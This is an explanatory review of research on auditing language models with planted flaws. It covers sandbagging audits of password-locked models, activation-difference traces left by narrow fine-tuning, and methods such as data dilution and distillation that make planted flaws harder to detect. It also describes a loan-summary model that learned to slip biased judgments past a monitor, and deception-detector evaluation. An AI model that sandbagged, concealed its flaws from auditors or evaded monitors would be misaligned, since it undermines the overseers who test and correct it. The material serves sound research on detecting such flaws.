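AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Two other auditing games included models without planted flaws.

In the first, Treutlein and colleagues gave an auditor at Anthropic three of their saboteurs and two sound models. Using an automated tester that produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The tester's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the most suspicious scores. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection.

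Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a much harder audit at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, partly by having them imitate a weaker model. It also trained three models without this flaw and added distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

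A second team spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and mistook all three sound models for sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

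Natural sandbagging could be easier or harder to catch than planted sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models did not need to reason about when to underperform, whereas a model that sandbags naturally might reveal this in its written reasoning. But a model with its own motive for underperforming might resist the training that worked well on models with a password.

None of the audits described here included a natural flaw for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues, like Hubinger and his co-authors in 2023, recommend using many kinds of planted flaw. But the average success rate in AuditBench ranged from 22 to 51 percent depending only on how the researchers had planted and concealed the same 14 behaviours, and the success rate for a natural flaw could fall inside or outside that range.

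## Does planting a behaviour leave marks that make it easy to find?

Stewart Slocum used synthetic documents to plant false facts in language models, which he wanted as test cases for audits. The models sometimes mentioned these facts in conversations that had little to do with them, which made the audits too easy. Cloud and Slocum (2025) report in *Narrow finetuning is different* that two colleagues, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, then translated the models' activations into words and found the false facts there even before anyone had asked about them.

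Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested this observation systematically in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They found that simply subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning.

### Subtracting the original model

The test requires both the fine-tuned model and the original that the researchers started from. It doesn't require the fine-tuning data, or a prompt that sets off the planted behaviour. It has four steps:

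1. Run a piece of ordinary web text through both models and record the activations in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens (words or word fragments).
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Repeat this for 10,000 texts and average the differences, separately for each position.
4. Translate the averages into words, or add them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes.

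The averaged difference at position *j* is

*D*ⱼ = (1/10,000) Σ [*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original)]

where *h*ⱼ stands for the activations at that position and the sum runs over the 10,000 texts. Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out. What remains is whatever the fine-tuning added to the activations regardless of the text.

Two methods translate *D* into words. The logit lens scores possible next tokens directly from *D*, using the calculation that a model normally applies after its last layer. Patchscope, which worked better, uses a prompt that lists unrelated words, each paired with itself ("man → man", "hello → hello"), and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the activations at the question mark with a multiple of *D*. The model then tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the inserted activations.

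Minder and colleagues steer the model by adding a multiple of *D* back at every token as it writes, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning data that consisted only of number sequences. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the same model. In this case the trace showed the planted preference and not just the vocabulary of the training data.

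### How much do the traces reveal?

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models from four families, with between 1 and 32 billion weights:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F.
- Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Such training can make a model misbehave on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.
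- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One was the model with the preference for cats.

For each model, the researchers took the 20 words that Patchscope ranked highest. Depending on the model and the family, between 20 and 80 percent of these words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

They then gave the traces to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts, each to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5.

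| Information available to the agent | Models with broad purpose identified (grade 2 or higher) | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no traces | 39% | 1% |

The gap was even wider with a weaker agent that didn't reason step by step. It identified the broad purpose of 97 percent of the models when given the traces and 5 prompts, but only 12 percent when given 50 prompts and no traces, so reading the traces evidently takes little skill.

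The 91 percent is generous, because a grade of 2 requires only the rough subject. If a model had been trained on documents about a rise in productivity at Mercedes, "business strategy" would earn a 2. For the models trained on bad advice, the agent could get a 2 by naming medicine or finance without noticing that the advice was bad. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would need more detail, so the 30 percent in the last column is probably more useful.

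The subtraction also seems to depend on having a copy of the model from just before someone planted the flaw. Developers may have no such copy for a natural flaw, which could arise at any point in training. Minder and colleagues therefore also compared ten of the false-fact models with much earlier versions, from before chat training. The difference then included all of the chat training as well as the false facts, but the few tens of thousands of documents at the end of training still left a clearer mark than the chat training did. The traces were fainter than in the first comparison, but the agent's grades were not significantly lower.

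### Why is the trace there on unrelated text?

The researchers suspected overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict all of them slightly better by always representing "this is about baking" in its activations. This doesn't make its predictions worse during training, because no document is about anything else.

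To test the idea, they removed the trace and measured how well the model predicted text without it. Let *u* be the averaged difference *D* scaled to length one. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with

*h*′ = *h*(fine-tuned) − [*u* · (*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original))] *u*

This resets the activations to the original model's values along the direction of the trace and changes nothing else. If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text.

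The researchers tried this on Llama and two other open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Removing the trace made all three worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, Qwen and Llama got better, as the overfitting explanation predicts, but Gemma got slightly worse. As a control, they replaced activations along 64 directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. This generally had little effect, but in Gemma it was about as harmful on ordinary text as removing the trace. The researchers think fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that restoring any of the original activations disrupted it. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for Qwen and Llama but incomplete for Gemma.

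The traces also appear without LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Minder and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the traces became slightly stronger.

### Does broader training leave a trace?

If the trace appears because the training data all share a subject, training on varied data should leave little or no trace. Minder and colleagues checked this by comparing each of three models before and after its developer's own chat training. They found no clear trace, apart from a few Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" at one position in Qwen.

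This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The researchers didn't have the developers' training data, so they substituted a public set of conversations and gave the grader only a generic description of chat training. It is also hard to say which words would reveal that a model had learned to chat, because the test depends on the training having a subject, and chat training hardly has one. Many natural flaws could also lack a clear subject. A habit of flattering users, for instance, might come from small biases spread over conversations about everything.

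Three further models fell between these extremes. Other researchers had adapted them to answer questions about medical, food or satellite images, using examples that varied much more than the synthetic documents did. The traces were faint, but the agent did clearly better with them alone than with 50 prompts. It lost this advantage when it could also send the models five prompts. It often named the right subject at first, but then got sidetracked by describing imaginary images to the models because it couldn't send real ones.

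### Can unrelated data hide the trace?

One remedy is to make the training data less uniform. Minder and colleagues kept their 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text. Adding one piece for every ten documents was enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as documents, steering made a model's answers barely more like the training documents, although Patchscope still found a few relevant words in Qwen.

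Diluting the training data with web text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. The researchers measured this belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a choice between a true and a false account. In Llama, the smallest amount of web text removed the traces but also made the model less likely to endorse the false facts. This drop was considerably smaller in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the traces and the belief in the false facts.

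The experiment resembles one at Iowa State in which engineers cut notches of three widths to estimate the signal from a notch of zero width. A machinist can narrow a notch without changing its length or depth, but diluting the data can change a network's flaw as well as the mark left by planting it. If a tool then fails to find the flaw, the mark may be gone or the flaw itself may be weaker.

Diluting the bad advice with ordinary conversations reduced the traces but didn't remove them, and the agent still did better with the traces than with 50 prompts. The models remained misaligned, though in some cases they showed it slightly less often.

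The researchers also tried to prevent the trace by removing its directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. This helped only a little, and the agent's grades changed noticeably for only one of three models. Perhaps the models learned to represent the shared subject along other directions.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. This advice is sensible, but the method is unreliable. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) later found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made some planted behaviours harder to read and others easier.

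### How narrow fine-tuning differs from ordinary training

Cloud and Slocum expect narrow fine-tuning to leave a readable trace, among other problems. They call this problem salience, meaning that the planted subject becomes too prominent inside the model and may influence answers where it would normally play no part. They list the auditing game with a hidden objective as an experiment that salience might affect.

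Narrow training also leaves most of a model's behaviour unchecked. If the data consist only of insecure code, nothing in training corrects the model when its answers to medical questions get worse. Training on a broad mixture would penalise many such changes. Cloud and Slocum think this could limit what emergent misalignment reveals about commercial models.

They also suspect that behaviour learned from narrow data is fragile, so it carries over poorly to related tasks and disappears more easily when the context changes. This matters for audits that use further training to expose a flaw. In the sandbagging audit at the UK's AI Security Institute, training on a single correct answer was enough, but a habit from ordinary training might take more training to expose.

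Replying to Cloud and Slocum, a researcher from an earlier study of models that underperform without a password roughly estimated the size of this effect. In a toy experiment, the team had compared password behaviour learned from scratch with the same behaviour added by fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version was more fragile. The researcher's best guess was that the main study underestimated the number of examples needed to unlock a model by a factor of 2 to 10, and by no more than 100. If a similar factor applied to the sandbagging audit, an inspector might need ten correct answers instead of one, which would still be practical if the inspector knew the correct answers.

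Finally, a model may learn differently from the same data depending on when in training it sees them, and narrow fine-tuning always comes last. Cloud and Slocum suggest testing this by comparing a model that sees the data at the end of training with one that sees the same data spread evenly throughout.

They also give three reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning altogether:

- Researchers may understand an effect well enough to know that it doesn't depend on narrow data. For subliminal learning, the effect that produced the preference for cats, there is a theory that predicts it under much more general conditions.
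- Some commercial training is narrow. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune its models on their own data, and an experiment with narrow data is directly relevant to the resulting models.
- A model that schemes against its developers might have the same oddities. Its plans could be prominent in its activations even during unrelated tasks, and they could be fragile.

If scheming is always prominent, a tool that reads activations and finds planted flaws by their prominence could work on a schemer too. But Cloud and Slocum present this only as a possibility, and use it to argue that at least some test models should have these properties. Their argument doesn't justify a test in which every model has them.

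One reader objected that all training after the initial phase on web text is narrow, and that commercial models show the same oddities. Another replied that researchers' fine-tuning is even narrower. The results for chat training and image training support this reply, since the traces became fainter as the data became more varied.

### Are planted models damaged in other ways?

Traces in activations matter mainly to someone who can look inside the model. In 2026 a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for side effects that anyone could see in a model's answers. The team's informal note, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, covers the first two to three weeks of this work. "Fried" means that planting the behaviour has damaged the model in unrelated ways.

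The team tested models from AuditBench, models with emergent misalignment, and models that other researchers had trained to play characters such as a poetic or a loving assistant. It compared each with its original on general knowledge, on following precise instructions, and on refusing harmless requests. It also scored how coherent a model's preferences were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured perplexity on a million tokens of web text. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts a text:

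perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ₖ]

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ₖ is the probability the model gave the *k*-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Most of the models did well on general knowledge, the test a developer might run first. But almost all had much less coherent preferences than their originals, and they tended to be worse at following instructions and predicting web text. None came close to its original on the whole set of tests.

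Some models that normally reason before answering had also partly lost this ability. A version of Qwen that the AuditBench team had trained to defer to users produced a proper block of reasoning only 56 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the original. Sometimes it left the block out or filled it with stray tokens, such as the Chinese for "law enforcement". When the team forced the model to open a reasoning block, it still seemed able to use the block.

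The most serious problem for audits was that models repeated their training material unprompted. The AuditBench models play PRISM-4, which Sheshadri and colleagues attribute to "Nexus Research"; both are fictional. The names still came up when the Arcadia team left out the instruction to play this role. When asked what had inspired the author of an unspecified book, a model with a planted habit of flattery revealed that habit by replying that it was the way PRISM-4 communicates, including its personalised praise.

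The team counted such leaks in versions of Qwen that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2 percent mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact. Leaks with both features therefore make up roughly 3 percent of all completions. If they occur independently, an inspector who read 100 completions from these models would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing the hidden behaviour described in response to an unrelated prompt, without using any inspection tool.

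Arcadia Alignment accepts that severe, artificial flaws are useful for testing remedies, because a remedy that works on an extreme case should also work on milder ones. They are less useful for testing detection, because a severe flaw is usually easier to find, so finding one is weak evidence that a method would find a mild one.

### Is "fried" too strong?

Several researchers replied to the note. Abhay Sheshadri, who led the work on AuditBench, said his team deliberately trained its models without reasoning, because it is harder to train a model to keep a secret if it reasons openly. For Qwen, the team created a new conversation format with no place for reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning blocks. He also said that AuditBench's main results come from Llama, and that he would be somewhat surprised to see similar failures in other reasoning models with planted behaviours.

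When another researcher fine-tuned all the weights of a larger Qwen model on answers without reasoning, the model showed similar damage and completely lost its ability to reason. With LoRA, the result varied between runs, and some models came out normal. The damage may therefore come from training a reasoning model on answers without reasoning rather than from the planted behaviour. An auditor could still use it as a clue.

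Another commenter accepted that the loss of coherent preferences might be real but considered most of the other evidence weak. They argued that perplexity on web text is a poor measure for a model trained to hold conversations. The drop in general knowledge was small, and the models with larger drops had been trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, so nobody would expect them to answer exam questions normally. A model pushed hard towards goodness will also refuse more requests. The commenter concluded that the planted quirks are too prominent for a demanding audit, but that the models are not fried. They thought this prominence mattered little for studies of emergent misalignment or extreme characters, but wanted the Arcadia team to work on it for auditing games.

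The critics and the Arcadia team therefore agree on the point that matters most for testing inspection tools. They mainly dispute whether the models are broken in general, and a planted behaviour can be easy to find even in a model that otherwise works well.

A small team of independent researchers also reported widespread leaks in publicly available planted models, including ones with backdoors. They had the models continue many short openings, then ranked the results by the gap in perplexity between a trusted reference model and the planted one. A text ranks highly if it is likely under the planted model but unlikely under the reference model, as one would expect of memorised training material. Texts that revealed the planted behaviour were very often among the top 10 or 100.

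On AuditBench, an agent given these texts found the behaviour in 73 percent of audits on average, more than with any of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues had tried. Since AuditBench's main models are based on Llama, the leaks are probably not just a side effect of the unusual format used for Qwen. The independent team expects no such leaks from a future model that became deceptive by itself, so a tool that depends on them could perform far better in tests than in use. The team suggests that models used to test such tools should first have to withstand this ranking.

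## Does the way a flaw is planted change whether tools find it?

On AuditBench, an AI agent found the same 14 behaviours more than twice as often in some versions of a model as in others. The planting method may have caused this, but the AuditBench team did not make each behaviour equally strong in every version, so the agent may have done better where the behaviour was more obvious. Szablewski and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by planting each of three behaviours in up to seven ways and adjusting the training until every version showed its behaviour about equally often. They made 61 models this way, then used them to train another 96.

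### Making the flaws equally strong

The three behaviours are harmless. One group of models gives false advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer. Another favours Italian dishes when a user asks an open question about food. The third brings up submarines in conversations about military subjects.

The researchers measured the strength of a behaviour by its expression rate:

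expression rate = (answers that show the behaviour) / (relevant prompts)

The researchers gave each model 435 relevant prompts, and another language model judged whether the answers showed the planted behaviour. They then adjusted the learning rate and the length of training until the versions showed it at roughly the same rate. In the models based on OLMo, a small open model, the rates were 23 to 31 percent for cakes, 9 to 15 percent for Italian food and 75 to 81 percent for submarines. On unrelated prompts, the models in the main comparison showed their planted behaviour at most 1 percent of the time.

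Matching expression rates is a little like cutting a notch to the same length as a crack. It removes one obvious difference, but the flaws can still differ in other ways. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that theirs do. The difference was clear in the models they trained on synthetic documents about submarines, where a language model could guess the habit from ordinary answers, without seeing any activations. They left those models out of the main results.

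Expression rate might replace crack size in a POD curve. Researchers would plant one behaviour at several rates and plot how often a tool finds it at each rate. Szablewski and colleagues used only one rate per behaviour, so they have a single point on each curve. Behaviours with higher rates tended to be easier to read, but the behaviours also differed in subject, so the rate may not be the reason.

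### Putting the flaw into the original training

In six of the seven methods, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

The remaining method, integrated training, has no separate fine-tuning stage. It requires the developer's own training data, so the researchers chose OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had trained it with DPO on 378,301 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues took the version from just before DPO and repeated that stage with a small change to the data. For the Italian food habit, a language model rewrote the better answer in about 1.2 percent of the pairs to feature Italian food. The altered or added pairs never exceeded 2.5 percent of the total.

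This is the closest imitation so far of how a flaw might arise naturally. If the people who rate answers favour some habit, their preference will also be spread thinly through a large and varied dataset. The model learns the habit alongside many other things, and training on the rest of the data can correct side effects that narrow fine-tuning would leave in place.

The imitation is still incomplete because the altered pairs were written on purpose, all concern one subject, and enter at only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect fully realistic training to give significantly different results. They also expect flaws from earlier stages to be harder to detect, though they haven't tested this.

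Integration was less natural for their other base model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, because they planted the behaviour while putting the already finished model through OLMo's preference stage.

### Reading the planted behaviour with the logit lens

The logit lens, which Minder and colleagues also used, applies a model's final calculation to activations from an earlier layer, or to the difference between two models' activations, to get a probability for every possible next token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

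P(token *t*) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ · *h*)

where *h* is the list of activations and *u*ₜ is a list of weights belonging to token *t*. If words about submarines become likely while the model is answering a question about gardening, an inspector has a clue.

Szablewski and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the planted model's over 10,000 ordinary conversations and applied the lens to the result. A language model then picked the relevant words from the 100 most likely, and the researchers added up the probabilities of those relevant words. The table gives the totals for the OLMo models, from whichever of the last two layers had the higher total.

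| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Submarines | Italian food | Cakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Preference pairs | 20.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Preference pairs and unrelated data | 9.5% | 1.9% | under 0.1% |
| Conversations | 68.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Conversations and unrelated data | 16.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Synthetic documents | Left out | under 0.1% | 2.4% |
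| Synthetic documents and unrelated data | Left out | under 0.1% | 2.1% |

The lens's results on two of the submarine models differ by a factor of 20, although the models mention submarines at similar rates, on 75 and 81 percent of relevant prompts. A researcher who tested the lens only on the model trained on conversations would think it excellent, but would rate it much lower after testing it only on the integrated model.

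The order of the methods also changes from column to column. Conversations gave the clearest reading for submarines, preference pairs with unrelated data for Italian food, and synthetic documents for cakes. The order at the bottom of a column means little, because many of the smallest figures are no higher than noise. The researchers estimated the noise by scoring models for behaviours those models didn't have.

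### Were integrated models harder to read with other tools?

The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They gave it the differences between the planted and original models' activations on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Another language model, which wasn't told what the behaviour was, read the descriptions and made 240 guesses per model about what the fine-tuning had changed.

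With both this tool and steering with the activation difference, the integrated model had the lowest or second-lowest score in almost every comparison, for both OLMo and Gemma. The logit lens results were less consistent, as the Italian food column shows.

The ranking of the other methods often changed when the researchers switched from OLMo to Gemma. It stayed largely the same for Italian food but changed substantially for cakes. A ranking on one base model is therefore weak evidence of the ranking on another.

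Random variation between training runs doesn't seem to explain the differences between methods. The researchers trained each OLMo cake model three times, each time with the data in a different order, and the scores varied far less between runs than between methods. However, the tools generally did poorly on the cake behaviour, so its scores had limited room to vary.

The source of the training examples did matter. The researchers trained one set of submarine models on answers adapted from existing datasets, and another on prompts and answers written entirely by a language model. The expression rates were about the same, but the models trained on fully synthetic examples were generally harder to read.

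All these tests become harder without the original model for comparison. For Italian food, the activation oracle's scores varied greatly between planting methods when the researchers subtracted the original's activations, but were about the same for every method when they didn't. How much the planting method matters can therefore depend on whether the auditor has the original model.

### Distilled models are cheaper and often harder to read

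Integrated training took about four hours on four high-end processors, compared with about half an hour on one processor for ordinary fine-tuning. Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers to a set of prompts, can produce models that are similarly hard to inspect with much less computation. The researchers used a Gemma teacher with an OLMo student, or the reverse, and matched each student's expression rate to its teacher's.

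Guesses based on the activation oracle were right 41.1 percent of the time for directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time for students of those models. Average accuracy was lower for students on all three behaviours and with both base models. It was lowest for students of DPO-trained teachers, at 5.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for students of teachers trained on synthetic documents and 28.9 percent for students of teachers trained on conversations.

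Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves its own mark on the model. A student model never sees this data and learns the behaviour from the teacher's answers, which otherwise look like the teacher's normal writing. This seems plausible, particularly because the students also train on conversations, so the training method alone can't explain why these models are harder to read.

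Distillation evidently doesn't hide a flaw in every case. Some teachers had no planted flaw and showed the behaviour only because they were instructed to. Their students were among the easiest to read. But some of these students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, and others were easy to identify from their answers alone, so they don't make a clean comparison.

### Why did mixing in unrelated data have such different effects?

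Minder and colleagues found that mixing in one piece of ordinary text for every ten training documents substantially weakened the traces of narrow fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues used ten times that proportion and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle on OLMo models, mixing made the behaviour much harder to read in two, much easier in two, and about as easy as before in four.

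Their control for expression rate may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier experiment, dilution could weaken the planted belief as well as the trace. Here the researchers kept the behaviour equally strong, which sometimes meant training on more of the planted data. With preference pairs about cakes, the mixed OLMo version was trained on about 6,750 planted examples and the unmixed version on about 2,700. The extra training could have restored some of the trace. But the two versions trained on conversations about cakes had similar numbers of planted examples, so this can't be the whole explanation.

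The unrelated data that the researchers mixed with the conversations and preference pairs was also less varied than intended, because about 36 percent of it was duplicates.

A difference in tools doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) also used Patchscope, in a test much like the earlier one and on the same OLMo models. Mixing cut the share of relevant words from 4.6 to 0.3 percent for models trained on synthetic documents about Italian food, but the share rose slightly for the cake models, from 22.5 to 25.2 percent.

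Mixing in general chat data can also add new traces. When Wang and colleagues trained models to answer medical questions with a planted bias, adding this data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, the share of reasoning in bullet points rose from 1.5 to 11.1 percent, because the dataset was full of bullet points. The medical models' activations had almost no readable traces before mixing, so mixing had little to remove.

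Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to, which contradicts Minder and colleagues' advice. The evidence doesn't support either recommendation as a general rule. A team that mixes in data should check afterwards whether doing so removed the trace, weakened the flaw or changed the model's style.

### Does damage to a model make its flaw harder to read?

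One might expect a damaged model to be the easier one to audit, because the damage gives the inspector something to notice. Wang and colleagues found cases of the opposite. They judge a planted model by how closely it resembles the original on five checks:

- **Behaviour:** the model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent.
- **Knowledge:** it still does well on multiple-choice exams, including exams in its own field.
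- **Conversation:** another language model gives its answers about the same grades as the original's.
- **Reasoning:** another language model can't tell its written reasoning on school maths problems from the original's.
- **Activations:** the average difference from the original doesn't translate into words about the planted behaviour.

For the reasoning check, if the judge identifies the source correctly in a share *d* of cases, the score is

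score = 2(1 − *d*), up to a maximum of 1

Pure guessing gives *d* = 0.5 and a score of 1, while perfect identification gives a score of 0. None of the eleven earlier projects listed by Wang and colleagues reported all five checks. AuditBench and the work of Szablewski and colleagues reported only the behaviour.

They then examined Pando, a collection of small planted models that other researchers had released. Each is a version of Gemma with two billion weights that follows a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car. The rule might depend on the car's brand, price and number of seats. Pando's creators had trained the models in this test to answer only "yes" or "no". On average, these models kept 86 percent of the original Gemma's score for conversation but only 47 percent for reasoning.

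Wang and colleagues used DPO to replant the rules from 80 of these models in fresh copies of Gemma. The new versions followed the rules about as accurately and were much less damaged. An AI agent then tried to work out each rule using various tools. In general, the more a model's knowledge and conversation improved, the more the logit lens helped the agent. Changes in the results of the checks explained about 25 percent of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what the size of the rule explained. Most other tools showed no reliable relationship.

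In one model whose rule depended heavily on the brand, "BMW" appeared among the ten most likely words 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterwards, over the same six cases. The agent proposed a rule based only on price in four out of five runs using the readings from before retraining, but included the brand in four out of five using the later readings. The average accuracy of its rules rose from 56 to 76 percent.

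It was important to compare two versions with the same rule. Among the released models alone, those that knew more and conversed better also seemed easier to audit, even for an agent that saw only ten of a model's answers and used no tool. The model's general ability could not have helped that agent. The researchers traced the pattern to the rules, since a simple rule is easier to guess and does less damage when someone plants it. The pattern disappeared when they allowed for differences between the rules.

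### The evidence from the cake, food and submarine models

Wang and colleagues also applied their checks to 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues. When they used the logit lens without the original model for comparison, models with better knowledge tended to give clearer readings. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. It was 0.61 for conversation and 0.58 for reasoning.

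This evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Most of the pattern comes from a difference between planting methods, because the DPO models were both less damaged and easier to read than those trained on conversations or documents. The readings were also very faint. In the submarine model with the clearest reading, the relevant words had a combined probability below 0.1 percent, and the judge had counted fragments such as "Buccane" and "rail" as relevant. Szablewski and colleagues had found that middle-layer readings without a reference were no higher than noise.

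The relationship also disappeared when Wang and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations, and it didn't appear with the activation oracle. An integrated model can therefore be among the easiest to read with one tool and among the hardest with another. Similarly, in Boeing 727 inspections, a notch gave too strong a signal with some probes and too weak a signal with another.

### Planting a bias in a medical model

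To make the flaws more realistic, Wang and colleagues planted biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights. One group of models tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favours low doses for Asian patients.

The models were trained on multiple-choice questions, along with matching questions in which the patient did not belong to the chosen group. To count as successfully planted, the age bias had to appear on at least 60 percent of questions about young patients and at most 30 percent of the matching questions. Of 603 candidate models across the three biases, 163 passed tests of this kind.

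DPO preserved more medical knowledge than training directly on the biased answers. To repair some of the remaining damage, the researchers merged each DPO model with the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *q* *W*₁

*W*₀ is the original model's weights, *W*₁ is the weights after planting, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. Setting *q* = 1 gives the planted model, and *q* = 0 gives the original. The original passes every check except the one for behaviour, so the aim is to lower *q* as far as possible without losing the bias.

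In one model with the age bias, reducing *q* to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, but at 0.6 and below it became too weak to pass. Merging gave the best average score on the checks for all three biases, but it beat DPO alone by only about one percentage point or less.

An AI agent then audited all 163 models, and a judge graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent did best on race and worst on age, in large part because of what the models wrote in their reasoning. They mentioned the patient's group in 79 percent of biased answers for race, 44 percent for gender and 9 percent for age.

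Tools that read or change activations helped in audits of race bias, but steering towards honesty made audits of age bias worse. In one case, a steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The agent then looked for a bias involving lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age. Its average grade for that model fell from 3.1 to 1.0.

Whether these biases were easier to read in less damaged models depended on the bias. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that first estimates how activations in a middle layer will affect the last layer. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical knowledge tended to give clearer readings (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender or age bias, those that conversed better tended to give fainter readings (correlations of −0.40 and −0.49, respectively).

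### Is a harder test more realistic?

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models whose flaws were planted in many ways, including integrated and distilled models. This should keep developers from trusting a tool that detects only the traces of one kind of training. But a flaw can be hard to find for reasons unrelated to how realistic it is, so a tool that fails on a distilled model might still find a natural flaw.

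Resemblance to the original model is also an imperfect guide to realism. A natural flaw might develop along with damage to other abilities, in which case a model with a planted flaw that passes every check would have less of that damage than a naturally flawed one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks only approximate realism and that developers could train for high scores without making a model more natural. Arcadia Alignment gave a similar warning about its own measures.

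Small models limit the conclusions further. Szablewski and colleagues think that models with a billion weights are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception, and a planted fondness for submarines involves no deception. The medical biases are more serious and were planted in larger models, but they are still simple associations.

Neither team had a natural flaw to compare with the planted ones. On the 727, engineers could dissect the joints and measure the error in each trial's estimate of how well the inspection worked. Here, the tool scored 5.6 percent on one group of models and 41.1 percent on another. The difference shows that the planting method matters, but not which score is closer to what the tool would achieve on a natural flaw.

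## What happens when the tools are tried on behaviour nobody planted?

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know it is there. On the Boeing 727, where the cracks were natural, technicians confirmed them by breaking the metal open and looking. Deception is one of the flaws that worry researchers most, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples of it that they can label with the same certainty.

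Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether an answer fits this definition depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which may not be clear from the answer's text.

### Reflex, role-play or changed belief?

A model can mislead people without planning to, as an opossum does when it plays dead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model to approve or reject. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out how to hide its reasons each time, or it may have picked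 up a habit of criticising some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow, but they would want further experiments to confirm it. They raise the same question about the sleeper agents.

Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a part to play. One prompt in MASK, a published test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security incident at a store of classified documents. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novel would. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, although the model may have been writing a character who lies rather than trying to deceive anyone.

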